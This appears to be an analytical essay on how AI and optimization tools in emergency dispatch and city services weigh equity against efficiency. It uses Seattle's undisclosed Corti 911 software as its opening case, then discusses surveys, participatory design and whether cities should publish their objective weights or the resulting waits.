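In 2019 the department and Corti signed an agreement giving the company access to 911 calls to train its software. The same year, a city technology officer warned the department in a memo that experimenting with AI on medical calls posed equity risks. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of another Beekman article, reports that she knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias by race and gender and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but the recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that the memo also covered bias involving accents and disabilities.

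The memo came four years before the first live prompt, when the department was using the AI only to review completed calls. That was the easiest time to act on the memo's warning, because the department could have used recordings of those calls to compare error rates between groups of callers before the software influenced anyone's care.

The public learned what the software was doing when the Seattle Times published the article on June 14, 2026, two and a half years after the prompts began. In late May, two months after the newspaper started asking, the department had confirmed that there had been no disclosure or public review. Corti's name had appeared in print before the article, however, so "undisclosed" needs a small qualification. The Urbanist, a local news site, had listed it among the fire department's pilots in its coverage of the city's AI plan. Seattle IT's *Artificial Intelligence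 Usage Report* (2026), dated April 1, also mentions it, but in a paragraph about the police department and as a pilot for "non-emergency calls". A resident reading that would probably not have guessed that the software was listening to every 911 medical call.

Seattle's surveillance ordinance addresses such cases by requiring a review of technologies that observe or analyze people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The fire department's dispatch software, which recommends which units to send, went through this process, and Garcia and Jones (2022) examined its use for the city auditor in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*. Corti's call software had no such review, and Constantin (2026) notes in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* that the city council had not reviewed it either.

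The department has been more careful with its newest Corti product, an app that transcribes what patients tell ambulance crews. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated August 31, requires crews to tell patients about the transcription where possible and to leave it off if a patient objects. Crews check the text before using it. These rules are sensible for a note-taking app, but they make the lack of any notice to 911 callers look odd, because a prompt during the call can affect whether a crew comes at all. An opt-out would be harder to offer during an emergency, but the department could easily have posted a notice on its website.

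On September 8 the council's public safety committee questioned Scoggins, mostly about the nurse line. Its chair, Bob Kettle, wanted the city to track waits for ambulances that nurses order and to consider time standards for them. Scoggins replied that AMR was responsible for tracking these calls because they were "now out of our system". The city can't impose a standard alone, because AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change. Some other cities with nurse lines track these waits and set limits on them. Kettle's proposal would help transferred patients more than a debate about the algorithm would, because it would help everyone a dispatcher transfers by mistake, with or without a prompt.

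Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the software's effectiveness, but they gave no details. After the memo became public on November 5, experts called for the department to suspend the software until a public evaluation was complete. If the prompts caused the 32% rise, turning them off would cut transfers by about a quarter and send more ambulances to minor calls. Without records of how long transferred patients wait, neither the department nor its critics can tell whether suspending the software would do more good than harm.

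## Choosing the weights in public: surveys, participation and the case for leaving them unstated

Seattle did not tell residents about the software that monitors their 911 calls, so they had no chance to argue about it. One remedy is to let the people affected by a trade-off, or their elected representatives, decide how to make it. Analysts can show officials a set of plans, researchers can survey the public, or residents can help write the objective function.

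### Showing officials a set of plans

Rider's model for fire companies and the trade-off curves of Enayati and colleagues both let officials compare plans before choosing one. *Modelling Effectiveness-Equity Trade-Offs in Public Service Delivery Systems* (1991) does the same for services with several branches, such as libraries. Its models show how a city's total output changes as it spreads resources more evenly.

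Officials who see such a set can choose among results instead of choosing a weight. In the three-base example, they might choose Base 2 as a reasonable compromise, although no value of λ would lead the optimizer to pick it. The council would then have no weight to publish, but it could still publish how long people in each zone would wait.

A study of building safety gives an idea of what officials might see. Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, trained programs to sort complaints to New York City's Department of Buildings. They tested two of the programs on 167,379 boiler records, where the choice was whether to send an inspector.

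| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Defective boilers found | 12,441 | 13,001 |
| Defective boilers missed | 729 | 169 |
| Needless inspections | 41,407 | 46,438 |

The second program finds 560 more defective boilers but orders 5,031 more needless inspections, about nine for each extra defect. It scores higher under the researchers' reward, which apparently penalizes a missed defect 26 times as heavily as a needless inspection. Most officials could probably say whether finding one more defective boiler is worth nine needless inspections, though few could say whether 26 is the right number.

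Aldridge and colleagues consulted the department's intake staff about how to describe the problem, but they don't report asking officials to choose between the programs. There is much less evidence about what officials do with a set of plans than about how to calculate one.

The analyst also decides which measures officials see. If a chart compares the three bases only on average response time and coverage within 8 minutes, Base 3 drops off the frontier because it is the worst on both. Councilors would not see that it cuts the wait in Far from 20 minutes to 12.

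### Asking the public

Economists use discrete choice experiments to find out what people would give up for a better service. *Patient Preferences for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Care in South Africa* surveyed adults across the country in April and May 2022. Respondents compared 18 pairs of hypothetical services, which differed in response time, chance of survival, who provided the care, distance to a suitable hospital and the cost of transport.

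The simplest way to analyze such answers gives each service a score, V:

V = b₁ × (response time) + b₂ × (chance of survival) + …

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(V_B − V_A))

The analyst looks for the values of b that best fit people's choices. Suppose an extra minute lowers V by 0.05 and an extra percentage point of survival raises it by 0.10. Respondents would then split evenly between a service that arrives in 10 minutes and saves 8% of patients and one that arrives in 14 minutes and saves 10%. They would accept two extra minutes for each extra percentage point of survival, and a planner could use that ratio as a trade-off parameter. The South African researchers used a version that lets the values of b differ between respondents.

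Other surveys have covered decisions that governments were considering. Ringburg (2009) measured what the Dutch public would pay for the lives saved by helicopter ambulances, while policymakers were discussing whether to extend the service from 12 to 24 hours a day. *Preferences for centralised emergency medical services* (2019) asked people to weigh factors such as travel time and waiting time against the risk of dying, to see whether they preferred local or centralized emergency care.

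Survey answers about waiting times depend on the emergency. Nimmo (2019), in *Views on ambulance service waits revealed*, reports that 85% of a Scottish citizens' panel put a fast or prompt response first, but that most people would happily wait longer for better care if their lives were not at risk. Using a single public value for a minute of waiting in every emergency would misrepresent both views.

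The answers can also depend on how researchers ask. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues ran experiments with 1,348 people, drawn from the Swedish public and international experts on health-care priorities. Acting as policymakers, participants first did a matching task, which shows what combination of health risk and cost would make two treatments equally good to them. They then chose between treatments they had rated as equal. If they had been indifferent, one would expect a fairly even split, but the public chose the treatment with the lower health risk 92% of the time, and the experts chose it 84% of the time.

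So a city could run two competent surveys and get two different weights. Experts were only slightly more consistent, so asking them instead would not solve the problem. *Factors that Influence the Way Communities Respond to Proposals for Major Changes* points out that a discrete choice experiment also reveals little about why people prefer one option. The study therefore used interviews with people in two urban areas of England, one of which was in the middle of a consultation on changes to emergency services.

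Surveys have a further problem when the question is how much protection a minority should get. If people in the three-base example vote for the base closest to them, and residents are distributed like calls, Base 1 wins with 60% of the vote, and the survey only repeats the population weights already in the average. Researchers could describe the plans without telling respondents which zone they live in, which is close to Rawls's veil of ignorance, but somebody would still have to decide how to combine the answers.

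### Helping to write the objective

An English research program called PhOEBE involved patients in choosing measures of ambulance performance, partly because there was no consensus on what made a good measure. *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus* describes how the researchers narrowed a long list of candidates in three stages. They first held a meeting of people from several groups with a stake in the service. They then ran a Delphi study, in which participants typically answer questionnaires over several rounds and see how others responded. Finally, they held a workshop for patients and the public.

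*A coproduced patient and public event* (Irving, Turner and colleagues, 2017) describes an event that the PhOEBE researchers planned with the program's patient and public group to get public feedback on little-known and complex parts of performance measurement. The researchers evidently thought that people without technical training could discuss such details if somebody explained them properly.

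This process produces a shorter list of measures, but an objective function also needs weights. A service that tracks survival, pain and waiting times must still decide how much pain it will accept in one patient to improve another's chance of survival.

The New York complaint study went a step further. Its reward, in outline, is:

r = α₁ × speed − α₂ × cost + α₃ × equity + α₄ × retention

The four weights add up to 1. The equity term penalizes any gap between richer and poorer areas in the rate at which the program correctly marks complaints as urgent. Conversations with tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn helped persuade the researchers to include the last term, which rewards keeping housing units in use. In tests, one of the programs came close to treating income groups equally when α₃ was above zero, but it processed about 4% to 7% fewer complaints.

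Residents did change an objective here, but Aldridge and colleagues don't report how many tenants took part or whether any of them helped set the four weights. The researchers recommend that the city publish the weights as policy statements, open to democratic review.

*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) proposes involving residents even before anyone writes a formula. Residents, policymakers and modelers would work out together what causes what, including delayed effects and feedback loops. In 1972, residents of New York's South Bronx might have described the feedback loop between fires and abandoned buildings, which RAND's response-time formulas left out. They might have misjudged its strength, but the modelers would have had to consider it.

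### The case for stating the weight

In *On Equity in Providing Public Services* (1978), Savas lists four principles for distributing a service fairly: equal payments, equal outputs, equal inputs and equal satisfaction of demand. The principles lead to inconsistent plans because they rest on different values. Savas concludes that choosing between values is "ultimately, a political process".

The town and rural district from the German section show how far the principles can diverge. The two areas share 18 ambulances, and the town has ten times as many calls. Equalizing outputs, measured as response times, gives each area nine ambulances and an average wait of 12 minutes. Equalizing inputs per call gives the town about 16 ambulances and the district about 2, with average waits of 9 and 25.5 minutes. If the service says only that its plan is "equitable", nobody can tell which of these it means.

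Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, show how such a choice can happen without debate. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at an American company whose subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the team switched to predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500, because approval was much more likely above that level.

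Under the first definition, nearly everybody had some chance of reaching a dealer, while under the second, people with scores below 500 might never reach one. The second is not clearly worse, though, because matching people to dealers' past decisions would have preserved any bias in those decisions. The team did not discuss which was fairer. They chose based on cost and the available data, and the project stopped when the predictions were little better than chance.

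A stated weight, like the written assumptions of New York's analysts, is open to challenge. A resident can dispute it, an auditor can check whether the service follows it, and a new council can change it.

Unstated rules usually escape such scrutiny, according to *Decision Rules and the Distribution of Urban Public Services*, a training text by Lucy and Mladenka. The rules look fair because officials apply them evenly, and technical language hides who gains. In Oakland and Houston, libraries with more loans got more money and staff, which favored middle- and upper-income neighborhoods, where residents borrowed more. Police officials in Boston, Charlotte, Houston, Richmond and Rochester said they tried to respond equally fast in every district, but only Boston kept the figures that could show whether they succeeded.

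A formula can also contain a weight that its designers never set. Chen and Hooker discuss a model that multiplies total service by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. It appears to have no trade-off parameter, but multiplying it out gives:

total × (1 − G) = total − (1/n) × Σ |uᵢ − uⱼ|

The right-hand side is an equally weighted sum of total service and a penalty for inequality. Chen and Hooker ask why that balance should suit every application. To ask the same question about a dispatch system, people need to see its formula.

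### Choices that a society would rather not see

*Tragic Choices*, a 1978 book by Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, examines how societies allocate goods when some people will die without them. Most of its examples come from medical technology, according to a Kirkus review. A society may believe that life is priceless, but it can't afford to save everyone. If it openly states whom it will let die and at what cost, it damages that belief, which it has good reason to keep. So it sometimes hides the choice, for example by giving it to a jury that doesn't have to explain its verdict.

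This argument applies well to ambulances. People who trust that help will come as fast as possible may call sooner, and voters may pay more willingly for the service. The closest-idle rule helps protect that trust. If the government published λ, it would be telling the residents of a village how little their extra minutes count.

An experiment gives some support to the worry. de Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, tested how 1,032 people reacted to openness in two kinds of decision. As the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes it, one decision was to close a library to fund a nonprofit organization, and the other was to build crosswalks instead of traffic barriers. Participants read that officials had decided in secret, had explained their reasons afterward, or had opened the whole process to the public. When the whole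 process was open, people tended to accept the library decision even if they disagreed with it, but they were more willing to protest the road safety decision. They were less likely to protest that decision if officials had only explained their reasons afterward.

These results support explaining a decision over making every step of it in public, but they don't support secrecy. According to the IBM Center, de Fine Licht considers either kind of openness better than none. The cases were hypothetical, and the experiment measured acceptance, which is a poor test of whether a plan is good. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually*, which reports another experiment with 1,099 people, found that how open people thought a process was depended more on cues, such as statements from outsiders, than on how open it was. A council could therefore win acceptance with a reassuring statement while keeping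 its dispatch rule hidden.

Health economists have had the same argument about rationing. The Office of Health Economics' *Our Certain Fate* reports Doyal's view that explicit criteria are essential to managing health care morally, and that hiding them may make clinicians' lives easier but doesn't serve patients. But it also reports that vagueness may leave people more satisfied than harsh explicitness. Both can be true, because patients who don't know about a choice can't be upset by it or contest it.

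Open conflict can also do some good. In the early 1960s, a committee that included community representatives chose which kidney patients in Seattle would get scarce dialysis treatment, and it was heavily criticized. In 1972, Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it. The criticism was one reason among others, and Congress would have had less to respond to if the committee's choices had been hidden.

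*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice, each with drawbacks: denying that it is tragic, delegating it, or taking responsibility for it. New York's fire department came close to delegation when it presented its firehouse closures as "objective analysis". Delegation may spare officials some guilt, but it does nothing for a family whose local firehouse closed. Concealment is easiest to defend when it protects a belief that everyone shares and benefits from, and much harder when one neighborhood unknowingly bears most of the harm.

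Even if weights are left unstated, others may be able to infer them from outcomes. Economists Behrman and Craig used differences in safety between neighborhoods to estimate how much weight a local government implicitly gave to each. They found that the weights were unequal and that greater equality would have considerably reduced total safety.

### Agreeing on a plan without a principle

People can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. A rural councilor might accept Base 2 because it is closer to Far than Base 1 is, and an urban councilor might accept it because it reaches 85% of calls within 8 minutes. If a consultant makes them agree on a value for λ first, they may never reach a deal.

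This is a good argument against making officials choose a number when they are deciding where to put a few stations. It works less well for dispatch, because a council can't vote on every call. The software needs a rule for cases that nobody discussed, and so does a planner who gets a third ambulance next year. Officials could still agree on limits in ordinary units, such as a maximum wait of 18 minutes, without agreeing on the reasons for them.

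### Lawsuits, lobbying and false precision

A published weight might also help somebody sue over unequal service, though such suits were already possible without one. *Legal Issues of Urban Service Distribution* names the US Constitution's equal protection clause as one of three main legal grounds, and the lawsuits over New York's fire companies, which the city won partly because of its written analysis, did not depend on a published weight. But since 1976 the Supreme Court has generally required proof of discriminatory intent in such cases, and a number that favors certain neighborhoods could help prove it. A city that can defend its weight has less to fear from this than one that would be embarrassed to explain it, so the risk of litigation is partly a reason to publish.

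Lobbying is a more serious concern. In the three-base example, raising λ from 0.40 to 0.42 moves the ambulance from Base 1 to Base 3. A well-organized group could push for that change while most residents ignored a debate over such a small number. But unpublished rules don't prevent lobbying. Lucy and Mladenka found that Charlotte's library planners gave some consideration to particularly outspoken neighborhoods, and that citizens' requests were the most important factor in siting new branches in Hartford. A survey of a representative sample is harder for an organized group to dominate than a public meeting. Ham and Coulter (2001), in *Explicit and implicit rationing*, argue that such decisions need both experts and lay people.

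The objection about false precision is the best supported of these three, and the New York complaint study happens to illustrate it. Aldridge and colleagues want to correct for the fact that residents of poorer areas report fewer of their problems. Their formula is:

estimated problems = reports / (1 − share of reports that are duplicates)

Suppose two areas each have 100 real problems.

| | Area A | Area B |
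|---|---|---|
| Problems that somebody reports | 100 | 60 |
| Reports for each of those problems | 3 | 1.2 |
| Total reports | 300 | 72 |
| Duplicate reports | 200 | 12 |
| Problems according to the formula | 900 | 86 |

The correction makes the bias worse because duplicates are most common where people report the most, so the formula inflates the count in Area A and hardly changes it in Area B. A program rewarded for equal treatment by this measure would escalate about ten times as many complaints from A as from B, although the two areas have the same need. With the raw reports, it would escalate about four times as many.

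Aldridge and colleagues say their highest priority for further work is applying the correction to the department's complaints, so their result of 4% to 7% probably depends on raw complaint counts, which they consider biased. A city that announced only the value of α₃ would make its policy sound exact while hiding this problem. The mistake can be found because the researchers published the whole formula, and keeping it private would not have improved the inputs.

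### Publishing the weight or publishing the waits

In the three-base example, the service could publish the effects of its plan instead of its weight (λ = 0.2). It would tell people in Far that they are 20 minutes from an ambulance, and that another plan would cut this to 12 but raise the time in Centre from 3 minutes to 10. Most residents could form an opinion about these times. The times also reflect the threshold, the zone boundaries and every other choice in the model, whereas λ is only one of those choices.

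Publishing effects avoids some of the objections to publishing weights. Councilors who agree on a plan but not on a principle can still publish the expected waits, and nobody has to interpret a number that combines minutes with a measure of inequality. But publishing effects doesn't avoid the objection from *Tragic Choices* and may strengthen it, because a list of waits by neighborhood identifies the losers more plainly than a parameter does.

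None of the experiments described here compared publishing a formula with publishing its effects, so the evidence comes mainly from the cases. It favors publishing effects, at least for public debate. The forecasts from New York's 2003 lawsuit showed residents what they stood to lose, although the city still carried out the closures. Chicago's neighborhood figures showed long waits that the average had hidden. Tonwe's published formula, by contrast, did not show how long rural callers would wait.

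Formulas matter more to auditors, especially before a system goes live. Published results would reveal the backward correction in New York only after the city had used the program for some time, and perhaps not even then, because the results would depend on the same faulty estimate of need. A service could give auditors the formula and data, and give residents each neighborhood's expected wait under the chosen plan and at least one rejected plan. Without the rejected plan, people in Far would not know that the service could have offered them a shorter wait.
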